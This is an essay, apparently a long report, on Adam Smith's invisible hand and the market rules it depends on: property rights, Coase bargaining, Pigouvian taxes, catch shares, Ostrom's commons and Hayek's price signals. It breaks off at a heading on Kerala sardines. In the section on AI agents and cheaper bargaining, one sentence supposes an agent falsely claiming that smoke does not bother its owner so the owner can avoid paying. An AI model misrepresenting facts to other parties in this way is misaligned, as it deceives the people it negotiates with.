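# Adam Smith's invisible hand as a mechanism: how market rules turn self-interest to ends nobody intends

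## What Smith said and what economists made of it

The invisible hand is a metaphor for how people who seek their own gain can benefit others without meaning to. The Scottish moral philosopher Adam Smith (1723–1790) brought it into economics. Economists now use it as shorthand for the claim that, under suitable rules, market participants who pursue their own gain produce a socially useful outcome that none of them intends.

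The claim depends mostly on the condition "under suitable rules". A burglar pursues his own gain as steadily as a baker does, but nobody expects the public to benefit from it. The two differ in how they get rich, and the ways open to them depend on property rights, contract law, monitoring, trading procedures and the conditions on which newcomers can enter. Together these rules form the market architecture. Economists since Smith have devoted much of their work to finding out which of these rules are necessary for the claim to hold.

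Smith used the phrase "invisible hand" once in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), in a chapter on import restrictions. It comes near the end of an argument whose several steps are more informative than the phrase itself.

### The argument of Book IV, chapter ii

British law at the time prohibited the import of live cattle, salted meat and woollen cloth, and put high duties on foreign corn. Smith wrote that these laws gave domestic producers a monopoly of the home market. He granted that such a monopoly draws labour and capital into the favoured trade, but he doubted that it makes the country richer.

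His first premise is that capital limits industry. An employer can keep only as many workmen as his capital will support, and the same is true of the country as a whole. A law therefore cannot increase the total amount of industry, only move part of it from one trade to another. The question is then whether capital would have gone somewhere better without the law.

Smith argued that a merchant whom nobody directs employs his capital as near home as he can, provided the profit is equal or nearly equal to what he could make abroad. In the home trade his capital is never out of his sight for as long. He also knows better the character of the people he trusts, and if they deceive him he knows the laws under which he must seek redress. Smith's example is an Amsterdam merchant who ships corn from Königsberg to Lisbon and carries fruit and wine back. Half his capital is in each port, where he can't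 see it. This makes him so uneasy that he brings part of both cargoes to Amsterdam, paying for a second loading and unloading and some extra duties, just to have the goods under his own eye for a while.

Smith discusses monitoring and contract enforcement before he mentions the invisible hand. The merchant keeps his capital at home because he can watch people there and sue them. Smith believed he had already shown that capital employed at home sets more domestic labour to work than the same capital employed abroad. The merchant's pursuit of safety therefore also provides employment for his neighbours.

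In the second step, the merchant chooses how to use the capital once it is at home. Smith defined an industry's produce as what it adds to its materials, and he held that profit is proportional to the value of that addition. An owner who wants profit will therefore look for the industry whose produce is worth the most.

Then comes a piece of addition. The annual revenue of a society, Smith said, is the same thing as the exchangeable value of everything its industry produces in the year. Write *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on for the value that each person's capital adds, and the revenue of the society is

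*R* = *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ.

National revenue is the sum of the value of what each person produces, so anyone who raises the value of his own produce while the others' stays the same raises the total by the same amount. By trying to make his own produce as valuable as possible, each person works to make the national revenue as large as he can, though he "intends only his own gain". In this, "as in many other cases", he is "led by an invisible hand to promote an end" that he did not have in mind. Smith hedged the conclusion by writing that a man who pursues his own interest "frequently" promotes that of society, and that it is not "always" the worse for society that he did not intend to.

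Smith also argued that each individual, in his "local situation", can judge far better than a statesman which use of his capital will yield most. Protecting a home industry amounts to overruling that judgement. Smith thought such protection almost always useless, if the domestic product is as cheap as the foreign one, or hurtful, if it is dearer. A tailor, he noted, buys his shoes instead of making them. With glasses, hotbeds and hot walls, good wine could be made in Scotland at about thirty times what it costs to buy abroad, but Smith thought it would be absurd to ban foreign wine to encourage Scottish claret. He added that forcing capital into a trade is absurd in exactly the same way even when the disadvantage is only a thirtieth.

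Smith accepted that protection can sometimes establish a new manufacture sooner and let it become cheap in time. But protection lowers revenue now, and capital grows only when people save out of revenue, so he expected the country to lose more than it gained. Whether it does depends on how fast the protected industry learns, which is an empirical question. In the 1790s, Alexander Hamilton used Smith's ideas and method to reach very different conclusions about policy (Naked Keynesianism, *The Wealth of Nations at 250! Misunderstood icon of free markets*, 2026).

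The argument has weaknesses that later economics developed around. Adding up what each business produces works only if raising one's output leaves the others' unchanged. A tannery that fouls a river adds to its own produce but reduces that of the fishery downstream. The second step works only if profit follows the value of what the capital produces, and Smith asserted this in a chapter full of manufacturers whose profits came from laws that kept rivals out. He knew about such laws, and one of his examples is a Dutchman who set up a woollen works at Abbeville on condition that nobody else open one within thirty leagues. To a modern reader, the first step also partly describes something going wrong. If the merchant passes over a slightly better use of his capital in Lisbon because he cannot check on his partner there, his own country may gain, but the capital is not where it would produce most.

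### The landlord, Jupiter and the baker

Smith had used the phrase twice before. The *History of Astronomy*, an essay he probably wrote in the 1750s and that appeared in 1795, after his death, discusses how people in polytheistic societies explained nature. The invisible hand in this essay is a superstition that accounts for disorder. People attributed thunder and storms to gods and spirits, but they did not think the "invisible hand of Jupiter" was involved in ordinary regularities, such as fire burning and water refreshing, which happened by the nature of the things themselves.

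In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith's book on ethics, the invisible hand leads rich landlords. They care only about their own "vain and insatiable desires", and to satisfy these they employ thousands of workers to make luxuries. The workers live on what the landlords pay them, so the rich "advance the interest of the society" without knowing it. This happens because a landlord can eat only so much of his harvest, and he parts with the rest to get things he wants more. The mechanism differs from the one in the later book in that it involves no competition and no merchants comparing profits.

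The passage most people associate with the invisible hand does not mention it. Early in *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith wrote that we expect our dinner from the butcher, the brewer and the baker because of "their regard to their own interest" rather than their benevolence. This claim is about the two sides of a bargain, in which the baker feeds his customer to get paid and both can see the benefit. The merchant in Book IV, by contrast, benefits strangers he never deals with by adding to the nation's annual revenue, which he has never thought about. Popular accounts treat the two claims as one, but the second is much harder to establish.

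### The dispute over what he meant

Smith used the phrase in three different ways, and scholars have disagreed about how seriously he took it. Rothschild (1994), in *Adam Smith and the Invisible Hand*, argued that he regarded it as an "ironic but useful joke", though she conceded that her evidence is indirect. Earlier invisible hands in literature were sinister, as when Macbeth calls on the night's "bloody and invisible hand" to cover a murder. Smith generally kept the word "invisible" for fairies, nymphs and other superstitions. The people led by the hand are in each case contemptible or silly, which is hard to reconcile with Smith's mockery of the reformer for moving people about like chess pieces. The theory also needs an observer who can see what millions of others cannot, and Smith distrusted people who claimed to see that much.

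The literary part of Rothschild's case is the weakest. The phrase was in wide use before Smith, and according to *Adam Smith and the History of the Invisible Hand* it referred most often to God, so an eighteenth-century reader would more likely have thought of providence than of Macbeth. Rothschild makes a stronger point about Séguier, a French lawyer who defended the guilds against free-market reform in 1776. He argued that each guild member who works for his own benefit necessarily works, "even without willing it", for the whole community. Séguier was using the logic of the invisible hand to defend regulations that Smith wanted to abolish. On its own, the idea that selfish acts benefit the public can be used to defend any set of rules, so anyone defending particular rules has to show how the benefit comes about under them.

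Grampp (2000), in *What Did Smith Mean by the Invisible Hand?*, took the narrowest view. He read the phrase as concerning a merchant who keeps his capital at home, which adds to domestic wealth and so to the means of national defence. Smith's statement that the merchant who prefers domestic industry intends "only his own security" gives this reading some support. Minowitz (2004), in *Adam Smith's Invisible Hands*, objected that it excludes the many other processes in Smith's book by which societies prosper in ways nobody intends or understands. Smith's words "as in many other cases" support Minowitz. So does the second step of Smith's argument, which is about the value of produce and would hold even for capital that could never have left the country.

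The longest exchange was between two economists, Gavin Kennedy and Daniel Klein. In *Adam Smith and the Invisible Hand*, Kennedy (2009) held that Smith used a modest metaphor which economists reinvented from the 1930s onwards. In his account, some wanted a famous predecessor for their mathematics, while the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek wanted one for "spontaneous order", the idea that orderly institutions can develop without a designer. Kennedy concluded that the metaphor itself explains nothing. Klein (2009) replied in *In Adam Smith's Invisible Hands* that Smith's three uses of the phrase can be reconciled, and that it is a good label for the merits of liberty compared with the alternatives. He allowed that it is uncertain whether Smith meant it that way, but thought the question did not matter much. Klein and Lucas later added that Smith had placed the phrase near the physical centre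 of both books, which they took as a sign of its importance. This is weak evidence, because the phrase could have fallen there by chance.

Kennedy and Klein are largely answering different questions, Kennedy about Smith's text and Klein about whether the label is useful. Kennedy has the stronger case on the text. But his complaint that the metaphor explains nothing applies only to the phrase itself, since Smith's surrounding argument in Book IV does give an explanation, with premises that readers can check.

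### How the phrase became a principle

The modern reading owes a great deal to *Economics*, the 1948 textbook by the American economist Paul Samuelson, from which generations of students learned the subject. *The invisible hand that never was*, from the College of Coastal Georgia, quotes Samuelson's statement that Smith had "proclaimed the mystical principle" that each individual, in pursuing "his own selfish good", is led to achieve "the best good of all". On this principle, government interference was almost certain to do harm. Samuelson did not endorse this view. As a reader remarked on Kennedy's blog, Adam Smith's Lost Legacy (2009), he was warning students against a fallacy that he traced to Smith. Students still came away believing that Smith had said it. This version turned Smith's "frequently" into a universal law and replaced the annual revenue of a society with the best good of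 everyone in it.

Later editions, which Samuelson wrote with William Nordhaus, quoted the passage itself, but Schlefer (1998), in *Adam Smith did not mean what he is often made to say*, showed that they had cut and spliced Smith's sentences without marking the gaps. In their version, every individual tries to employ his capital so that its produce is of the greatest value. They left out the other aim Smith named in that sentence, supporting domestic industry, and his point that a merchant keeps his capital at home because he can watch it there and knows the courts. Students therefore read Smith's conclusion without the institutions he had used to reach it. Kennedy (2010), in *Paul Samuelson and the invention of the modern economics of the invisible hand*, added that the textbook reading conflicts with what Smith taught about metaphors in his lectures on rhetoric.

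AdamSmithWorks' *Inventing the Invisible Hand* (2018) describes a second route, through the University of Chicago. In the 1930s Frank Knight and Jacob Viner taught Smith there mainly as a founder whose theory of value was mistaken, and they resisted attempts to claim him for a political party. Viner had already written in 1927 that Smith saw self-interest and competition as "sometimes treacherous to the public interest" (reprinted on the blog Conversable Economist, 2026). Their students George Stigler and Milton Friedman were less cautious. Stigler called self-interest the "crown jewel" of *The Wealth of Nations*. Friedman used the invisible hand to argue for limited government, and in 1980 he made that argument on television in *Free to Choose*, a series he had wanted to call *The Invisible Hand*. It drew an estimated three million viewers.

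Economists today usually state the idea with its conditions attached. For Spence (2025), in *Adam Smith at 250*, the invisible hand allocates resources efficiently "as long as certain conditions" hold. Several reassessments for the 250th anniversary of *The Wealth of Nations* in March 2026 go further. Roncaglia (2026), in *Adam Smith and the Moral Foundations of Political Economy*, rejected the reduction of the hand to "automatic market optimality" and stressed how much Smith relied on institutions, justice and public action to sustain a commercial society. Besley and Ghatak (2026), in *Moral Sentiments in Market Economies*, blamed this caricature on simplifying assumptions that later economists built into their models. Those economists assigned self-interest to markets and the repair of market failures to governments, and they treated a firm's profits as separate from the values of its workers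 and owners. Smith made no such divisions, and he saw trust and legal institutions as central to a market economy.

The claim at the start of this report is therefore a reconstruction. It is broader than the argument of Book IV, which is about one country's capital, and far more conditional than the textbook principle. Rothschild has doubts about the metaphor, but she states the condition well: the invisible hand works only if people pursue their interests within the rules, without resorting to force or to political influence over the rules.

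### One loaf of bread

A single sale can introduce the terms economists use to make this precise. A loaf costs a baker 2 to make. It is worth 5 to a buyer, meaning she would pay at most 5 for it. She buys it for 3.

The *surplus* of a trade is what the good is worth to its buyer minus what it cost its seller, here 5 − 2 = 3. At a price of 3, the buyer gets 2 of this (5 − 3) and the baker gets 1 (3 − 2). The price divides the surplus but doesn't change its size. At 4.90 the surplus would still be 3, but nearly all of it would go to the baker. Any price between 2 and 5 makes both of them better off, so both will agree to the trade. The invisible-hand claim, applied to this single trade, is that the baker cares only about his 1 but has to bring about a gain of 3 to get it.

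An outcome is *Pareto efficient*, a term named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, if no change could make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. While the loaf sits on the baker's shelf, the outcome is not efficient, because a sale would help both parties. Once the buyer has the loaf, the outcome is efficient if no further trade would benefit everyone involved. This is a modest standard, because an outcome can meet it and still be unjust. For example, a town in which one man owns all the bread and enjoys every crumb may be Pareto efficient.

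An *externality* is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others and that no price reflects. If smoke from the baker's oven does damage of 1 per loaf to a neighbour's washing, each trade creates value of 2 instead of 3. If the damage is 4, the trade destroys value (3 − 4 = −1), but the baker and buyer want it as much as before, because neither pays for the damage. Economists call an effect that works through prices, by contrast, a pecuniary externality. When a second baker opens and the price falls from 3 to 2.50, the first baker loses 0.50 on each loaf he still sells, but his customers gain the same 0.50, so no value is lost. Such effects are an ordinary part of how markets work.

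The sale also took some effort to arrange. A *transaction cost* is the cost of finding a partner, bargaining, writing an agreement and enforcing it. The Amsterdam merchant's second unloading was one such cost. For a loaf bought on the corner, it is close to zero. If the buyer had to cross the county, weigh the bread and hire a lawyer, and doing so cost 3.50 in total, a trade worth 3 would not happen, and nobody would observe the loss.

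### Ways to gain without serving anyone

The baker in this example serves his customer because he has no easier way to get her money, but in real life he may have several. The British economist Lionel Robbins, whom Rothschild quotes, held that "the hand of the lawgiver" removes the self-interested options that conflict with the public good. The baker has four main options of this kind, and a different part of the market architecture is meant to block each.

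| Way to gain | What happens with the loaf | What is meant to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Taking | Somebody walks off with the loaf and pays nothing | Property rights and their enforcement |
| Shifting costs | The baker saves 0.50 with a dirtier fuel, and the neighbours bear 1 in soot | Property rights that cover the damage, liability, or a tax on smoke |
| Cheating | The baker sells for 3 a loaf padded with sawdust, which cost him 1 and is worth 1 | Contract law, monitoring and reputation |
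| Overcharging | The only baker in town raises the price from 3 to 4.50 | Competition and free entry |

Theft and overcharging can do harm by preventing production and trade. If the thief values the loaf at 5, the gains and losses on the day of the theft still add up to 3, as they did with the sale. The loss comes the next day, when the baker does not bake because he expects to lose 2 on every loaf. Overcharging also leaves the total unchanged if the same people keep buying. But if a second customer values a loaf at 3.20, the price affects how many loaves are sold. At a price of 3, the baker sells two loaves and makes a profit of 2. At 4.50, he sells one and makes 2.50. He gains 0.50, but a trade that would have created 1.20 does not happen.

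Political influence has no row of its own because it is a way to get permission for what the other rows list. An act of Parliament helped the producers in Smith's chapter overcharge their countrymen, and Smith compared these producers to "an overgrown standing army" that could intimidate the legislature.

No single market rule can replace the others. Competition, for example, hurts the buyers it is meant to protect when they cannot tell sawdust from flour. An honest baker loses money on any loaf sold for less than 2, while a baker who pads his loaves can charge 1.90 and still make 0.90 on each. With free entry and no check on quality, the honest baker goes out of business.

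## Property rights: who bears the costs and keeps the gains

Property rights protect the baker's loaf from thieves. They also determine which results of a decision fall on the person who makes it, and much of the invisible-hand claim depends on this second function.

### What an owner has

Economists usually divide ownership into four rights. The owner of a field may use it, keep the income from it, exclude others from it, and transfer it. In *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, Demsetz (1967) described any sale as an exchange of two bundles of such rights, and wrote that the value of the rights determines the value of the goods. A field with permission to build sells for more than an identical field without it.

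The right to income means that an owner who sows badly gets a poor harvest. That right is worth little without the right to exclude, because a neighbour could then reap what she sowed. The right to transfer makes her care about what happens after she has finished with the land. An eighty-year-old owner has a reason to plant walnut trees, since a buyer will pay more for a field with a young orchard, but a tenant with two years left on his lease does not. Demsetz compared the private owner to a broker between the present and the future.

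The four rights can belong to different people. Demsetz quotes an anthropologist's account of Indigenous hunters around Quebec, whose beaver houses had owners by the early eighteenth century. A starving man could kill and eat another man's beaver if he left the fur and the tail. He could use the meat, but the owner kept the income from the fur.

Property rights also allow owners to harm others in certain ways. As Demsetz put it, a man may be free to hurt a competitor by making a better product, but not by shooting him.

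### A pasture with and without an owner

Suppose *n* cows graze a pasture. Each yields milk worth 12 − *n* in a season, because every additional cow leaves less grass for the others. The herd's milk is therefore worth *n*(12 − *n*). Keeping a cow costs 2.

If anyone may use the pasture, herders keep adding cows until the yield per cow, 12 − *n*, falls to the cost per cow, 2. That happens at 10 cows. Together they yield 20 and cost 20, so the surplus is zero and the village is no better off for having the pasture.

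A single owner would choose *n* to maximise the surplus

*n*(12 − *n*) − 2*n* = 10*n* − *n*²,

which is largest at 5 cows. These yield 35 and cost 10, leaving a surplus of 25.

The sixth cow shows why the results differ. It yields 6 and costs 2, so a herder who adds it gains 4. But it cuts the yield of the other five cows from 7 to 6 each, which costs their owners 5. The herder ignores that loss because it falls on other people. A single owner would bear it herself, so she would stop at five.

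In an intermediate case, *k* herders share the pasture and can keep everyone else out. If the others have *M* cows between them, a herder with *m* cows earns *m*(10 − *M* − *m*), which is largest when *m* = (10 − *M*)/2. When all *k* herders choose this way, each keeps 10/(*k* + 1) cows.

| Who may graze | Cows in total | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| One owner | 5 | 25 |
| Four herders | 8 | 16 |
| Nine herders | 9 | 9 |
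| Anyone | 10 | 0 |

Instead of keeping cows herself, the owner could let anyone graze them for a fee of 5 per cow. Herders would then add cows until 12 − *n* = 7, again at 5 cows, and she would collect the 25 in fees.

### When property rights arise

Owning the pasture is worthwhile only if keeping others out costs less than it brings in. If fencing and guarding the land cost 30 a season, enclosing it to gain 25 would be a waste. But if the price of milk doubles, the surplus under a single owner rises to 60, and the fence is worth building.

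Demsetz argued that property rights develop when the gain from making people take account of their effects on others comes to exceed the cost of doing so. New markets and new technology can both bring this about.

His main evidence was the fur trade, which the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock had studied among the Montagnais of the Quebec region. Before the trade became established, people hunted for food and for the few furs their families needed. One hunter's success left less game for the next, but the loss was too small to be worth preventing. A Jesuit who spent the winter of 1633–34 with them recorded no private holdings of land. The trade then raised the value of furs and the amount of hunting. By the early eighteenth century, groups were taking temporary hunting grounds about two leagues square. An account from 1723 describes hunters marking their grounds by cutting crests into trees.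 By mid-century the territories were fairly stable. On the Labrador Peninsula, some families divided their land into quarters, hunted a different one each year, and kept a reserve in the middle for bad seasons.

No such rights developed on the southwestern plains. Demsetz explained that the animals there had less commercial value and wandered over wide tracts, so a boundary would have cost more to maintain and brought in less.

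The theory fits this geography well, but Demsetz chose the cases to illustrate it, and he said that a rigorous test would need much more work. The theory is better at explaining when rights would be worth having than how a group agrees on them or who gets the land. Nine herders who share the pasture earn 9 between them. If one encloses it, the surplus rises to 25, but the other eight lose their living unless he compensates them.

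Demsetz's second argument for private ownership is that it reduces the number of people who have to agree. In his example, a farmer on communal land offers to pay an engineer to stop building a dam. The engineer can promise to stop, but he can't promise that another engineer won't start, because everybody has the right to build there. The farmer would have to bargain with the whole community. If the engineer owned the land, the farmer would have to bargain only with him.

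### Bargaining over smoke

Private ownership does not by itself make a factory owner care about smoke that drifts onto the next property. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) asked what happens to such effects when the people involved can bargain.

Suppose a factory's smoke does $100 of harm a year to its neighbours, and a filter costing $60 a year would prevent it. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the factory would have to pay them at least $100 a year for permission to smoke, so it buys the filter. If the factory has the right to smoke, the neighbours can offer it between $60 and $100 a year to install the filter, and both sides gain. The air is clean in either case, and the right determines only who pays.

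Coase applied the same logic to a farmer and a cattle-raiser whose steers trample the farmer's crops. Suppose a third steer would destroy $3 worth of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable, keeping that steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he is not liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to get rid of it, so he gives up $3 by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him.

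Coase also objected to treating such disputes as a question of how to restrain whoever does the harm. Protecting the farmer harms the cattle-raiser, and the cheapest solution may be for the farmer to move. In one of his examples, a farmer makes a profit of $2 a year from a strip of land, and cattle do $3 of damage to its crop. If the cattle-raiser has to pay for the damage, both would be better off if he paid the farmer $2.50 to leave the strip unplanted.

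This assumes that bargaining costs nothing. Coase called the assumption "very unrealistic", because every deal has transaction costs. Suppose that transaction costs in the smoke example are 50. If the factory has the right to smoke, a deal would save 40 (100 − 60) but cost 50 to arrange, so the smoke continues. If the neighbours have the right, the factory buys the filter without needing a deal.

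But the neighbours should not always have the right. If the filter cost 130, it would be cheaper to put up with the smoke. The table shows the total cost to both sides in each case, assuming that neighbours with the right can stop the factory from smoking.

| Filter costs | Bargaining costs | Factory may smoke | Neighbours may forbid smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 60 (neighbours pay for filter) | 60 (factory buys filter) |
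| 60 | 50 | 100 (smoke continues) | 60 (factory buys filter) |
| 130 | 0 | 100 (smoke continues) | 100 (factory pays for permission) |
| 130 | 50 | 100 (smoke continues) | 130 (factory buys filter) |

When bargaining is free, the two columns are the same. When bargaining costs 50, the law determines whether the cheaper outcome occurs, and neither assignment of rights is better in both cases.

Economists call the result for costless bargaining the Coase theorem. Medema (2020) separates two claims within it. The first is that rational parties with no transaction costs will reach an efficient outcome whoever starts with the right. The second is that they will reach the same outcome whoever starts with it. This needs further conditions, chiefly that a person's wealth does not limit or change what a thing is worth to him in money. Suppose the neighbours would refuse 90 to put up with the smoke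 but have only 40 between them and cannot borrow. They can't buy the filter, so the smoke continues if the factory has the right and stops if the neighbours have it. Both outcomes are Pareto efficient, but the neighbours would clearly prefer the one without smoke.

Demsetz applied the argument even to slavery. A slaveowner who can sell people their freedom must consider what they would pay for it, so the cost of slavery to them enters into his decisions. But people whom the law treats as property will rarely have much to offer, and even an efficient bargain would not justify that law.

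### Pigou's tax

Coase was criticising an approach that economists had taken from the British economist Arthur Pigou, who wrote *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). These economists recommended making the factory pay for the harm, for example through a tax equal to the damage.

In the smoke example, the tax would be 100 a year for as long as the factory smokes. The factory would buy a filter that costs 60, but if the filter cost 130, it would pay the tax and keep smoking. In both cases it would choose the cheaper option without any bargaining, and the government wouldn't have to know the price of the filter. The fee of 5 per cow on the pasture works the same way, because at 5 cows it matches the harm another cow would do.

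But the government has to know how large the harm is. If it underestimates the damage and sets the tax at 50, the factory will pay the tax rather than spend 60 on a filter, and the neighbours will still suffer 100 of harm.

The tax also changes only the factory's incentives. If the neighbours could avoid the harm by moving at a cost of 40, the tax would still lead the factory to spend 60 on the filter, whereas two parties who could bargain cheaply would agree that the neighbours should move. And if the factory pays the tax and keeps emitting smoke, people who settle nearby increase the harm, and so the tax, without taking that increase into account.

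Which approach is better depends mostly on how many people have to agree. A farmer and a cattle-raiser can negotiate directly. Coase recognised that when smoke affects a whole city, private deals and a single firm owning everything might both be too expensive, and that direct regulation was an alternative. He insisted on comparing the costs of each arrangement, including the costs of running it.

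### Evidence from farms, fisheries and house plots

Until the end of the 1970s, most Chinese villagers farmed in production teams that pooled their work. If 30 families share a harvest equally, a family whose extra weeding adds 30 kilograms of grain gets only 1 kilogram of it. Under the household responsibility system, which replaced the teams, each family worked its own plot, met a quota for the state and kept the rest. Families still could not sell the land, so the reform mainly changed the rights to use it and to earn income from it.

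Lin (1992), in *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China*, estimated that the switch accounted for about half the growth in output between 1978 and 1984. Its effect was difficult to separate from those of other changes, because in 1979 the state also raised the price it paid for above-quota crops by about 40 percent, and farmers were getting more fertiliser. Lin therefore compared provinces that switched at different times, using data on 28 provinces from 1970 to 1987.

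In a 2012 dissertation, Xu objected that Lin had measured how many teams had switched by the end of each year, so some of the growth might have come before the reform. When Xu used the previous year's figure, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Sun and Chen responded in *Measuring the Effects of Decollectivization on China's Agricultural Growth* by using bad weather to predict which provinces would switch. They reasoned that droughts and floods pushed villages to abandon collective farming but did not affect the next year's harvest in any other way. They found that a complete switch raised output by roughly 30 percent, compared with about 20 percent in Lin's estimates.

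Their method has a weakness too. They dropped their controls for nationwide changes from year to year because weather barely predicted the switch when those controls were included. They still allowed for prices, fertiliser and irrigation, but any other national improvement could have inflated the result. Fan and Pardey, in *Role of Inputs, Institutions, and Technical Innovations in Stimulating Growth*, included agricultural research in their analysis and concluded that earlier studies had overstated the direct effect of the reforms, though that effect remained significant. In the studies that Sun and Chen reviewed, the reform's estimated share of growth ranged from no more than a fifth to over three-quarters, partly because the studies measured different kinds of growth. Most of them indicate that the reform helped, but the size of its effect is much less certain.

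Fisheries are closer to the pasture example. A regulator can limit the total catch, but boats then race to take as much of it as they can before the season closes. Under a catch share, each boat, community or cooperative gets a fixed percentage of the total and can often sell that share. A healthier fish stock makes the share worth more, so its owner has a reason to support lower catches now.

Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, tested this on 11,135 fisheries with catch data from 1950 to 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch fell below a tenth of its earlier maximum. By 2003, about 27 percent of the world's fisheries had collapsed. The rate among the 121 fisheries with catch shares was about half the rate among the rest.

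Regulators had introduced catch shares mainly in a few places, such as Alaska, Iceland and New Zealand, whose fisheries might have done better anyway, so the researchers compared fisheries in the same ecosystem or with the same kinds of fish. The catch-share fisheries were still about 7 percentage points less likely to have collapsed, and each further year under the system lowered the risk by about half a percentage point, roughly cancelling the upward trend elsewhere. This is good evidence for catch-share systems as a whole, but they include a scientific limit on the total catch, which many of the other fisheries may have lacked. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from dividing the catch into shares.

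A study of land titles has a stronger design than the work on farms and fisheries. Galiani and Schargrodsky (2010), in *Property rights for the poor*, followed families who had occupied land in a poor suburb of Buenos Aires in 1981. In 1984 a law expropriated the original owners so that the occupants could have titles. Some owners accepted the compensation, but others fought over it in Argentina's slow courts, and the families on their land stayed there without titles. Since the families had no say in the owners' decisions, those with titles and those without should otherwise have been similar.

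In surveys from 2003 and 2007, Galiani and Schargrodsky found that families with titles had invested substantially more in their houses, lived in smaller households and given their children more education. Better access to credit did not explain these effects, although many people had expected titles to help mainly by giving the poor collateral. The results come from one suburb and measure what a title adds for people who already live on the land, so they provide little evidence about the value of keeping strangers off it.

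### Commons without private owners

Demsetz defined communal ownership as a system in which no member of the community can exclude another, and he thought the users would find it hard to agree on limits. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that some communities do agree on them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she collected cases of villages that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for centuries without ruining them.

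One was Törbel, in the Swiss Alps. A rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the common pasture than they could feed through the winter. The official who enforced it could fine offenders and keep half of the money, so he had a personal incentive to catch them. The pasture had no private owner, but outsiders could not use it and villagers could not add cows at will. These limits make it very different from the pasture with ten cows and no surplus.

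Ostrom found that long-lived commons had clear membership, rules the users could change, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small. She also described failures, including fisheries off Bodrum and Izmir in Turkey, where competing groups of boats never agreed on limits. Her cases show that a shared resource doesn't need a private owner or a distant government if its users can keep others out and easily watch each other. The cases are not a random sample, so they can't show how often communities succeed.

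### Cheaper bargaining with AI agents

AI agents might make bargaining much cheaper. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) examine software that can search, negotiate and pay on somebody's behalf. They point out that transaction costs often consist of human work, which AI agents could do at very low cost. An agent could start negotiating over a holiday rental more than a year ahead and bargain with many landlords at once.

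Their chapter is mostly about shopping, hiring and similar transactions. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, extends the idea to pollution and noise. He works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He cites the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz, who showed in 1986 that externalities are pervasive when information is imperfect. He argues that AI agents could put a price on many of these externalities. For example, a delivery truck's agent might have to pay residents before using a street where a child has asthma, or else take another route.

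If AI agents cut the cost of bargaining over the factory's smoke from 50 to 5, neighbours without a right to clean air would buy the filter at a total cost of 65. That is 5 more than if they had held that right, compared with a difference of 40 at the old bargaining cost. Coase's result would then hold approximately in many disputes where it now fails, especially those with few parties and easily measured harm.

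Disputes among many parties are harder to settle, because people still have an incentive to let others pay even when communication is easy. Suppose the harm of 100 falls equally on 100 households, which must raise 60 for the filter. A household that contributes nothing saves 0.60 and will probably breathe the same air. An AI agent that served its owner faithfully might therefore claim that the smoke doesn't bother its owner. If the households instead have the right to clean air and the filter costs 130, the factory would gain by paying them a total of 100 to accept the smoke, but each household can block the deal and may hold out for more.

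Krier's answer to holdouts is a bargaining club. Each member privately enters the least he would accept, and software combines the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer with a common price, so that nobody gains by exaggerating. This works less well when people suffer very different amounts of harm. Suppose the factory offers each household 1.20. Ninety-nine suffer 0.90 of harm each, and one, with an asthmatic child, suffers 10.90. If everyone has to agree, that household will refuse, and a deal that would save 30 will fall through. If the software instead adds up the figures, that household has a reason to enter an enormous number and the others to enter zero. Krier also suggests charging people a fee based on the price they claim, which would discourage exaggeration but also penalise those who do suffer more.

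AI agents would not settle who has the right to begin with. Krier accepts that this is a collective choice that affects who ends up rich, and that courts would still have to enforce the deals. AI agents also could not bargain fully for people not yet born. Demsetz observed that future generations have nobody to put their claims on the market. Software could now present those claims, but it could not use future generations' money to make offers.

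Cheaper transactions can also create new externalities. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. When an AI agent can write a tailored letter for almost nothing, applicants send far more of them, and employers have to spend more on screening and may choose worse candidates. In the pasture example, open access can waste a similar saving. If keeping a cow cost nothing, a single owner would keep 6 cows and raise the surplus from 25 to 36. With open access, herders would add cows until there were 12, and none would give any milk. Some companies have responded to such externalities by charging for access. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, now lets site owners charge AI agents for crawling their pages, an approach that Shahidi and colleagues compare to Pigou's.

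## Prices and trading rules: how a market finds out what is wanted

The owner of the pasture could work out that five cows were best because she knew the price of milk. Without a price, she would have to work out what milk was worth from how many people want it, what else they might drink and how much other dairies can supply. Nobody has all this information.

### Hayek's tin

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that economists had misunderstood the problem an economy has to solve. The best use of resources would follow by logic if one person knew everybody's preferences and every available resource, but this knowledge is scattered among many people. A shipper knows of a steamer sailing half empty, and a factory manager knows of a machine standing idle this week. Such facts change quickly, and statistics omit them by lumping together things that differ in place and quality.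 Hayek concluded that the people who know these facts have to make the decisions, and he thought prices let them fit those decisions to what everyone else is doing.

Hayek's example is tin. If somebody finds a new use for it, or a source of supply disappears, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Tin users don't need to know which happened, only that they should use less. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, so the users of those substitutes also economise. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications system that lets a producer watch a few prices, as an engineer watches a few dials.

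The higher price also gives people a reason to act. Suppose the price of tin rises by 5 a kilogram. Replacing a kilogram of tin would cost a canner, who can use glass, an extra 3, and a solder maker an extra 15. The canner switches and saves 2, while the solder maker keeps buying tin. A planner who wanted to free some tin as cheaply as possible would also have the canner switch, but he would first have to ask both firms what switching would cost them, and both would have a reason to exaggerate.

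Hayek went a little too far in saying that the cause doesn't matter. A canner deciding whether to build a glass line that will last twenty years would want to know whether a mine has closed for good or its workers are on strike. Today's price could be the same in both cases. Prices for later delivery help, but somebody has to look into the cause before those prices can reflect it. Hayek accepted that the adjustments are probably never perfect and that they work less well when prices are rigid. He illustrates his argument with an invented example and gives no measurements.

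### Sardines in Kerala

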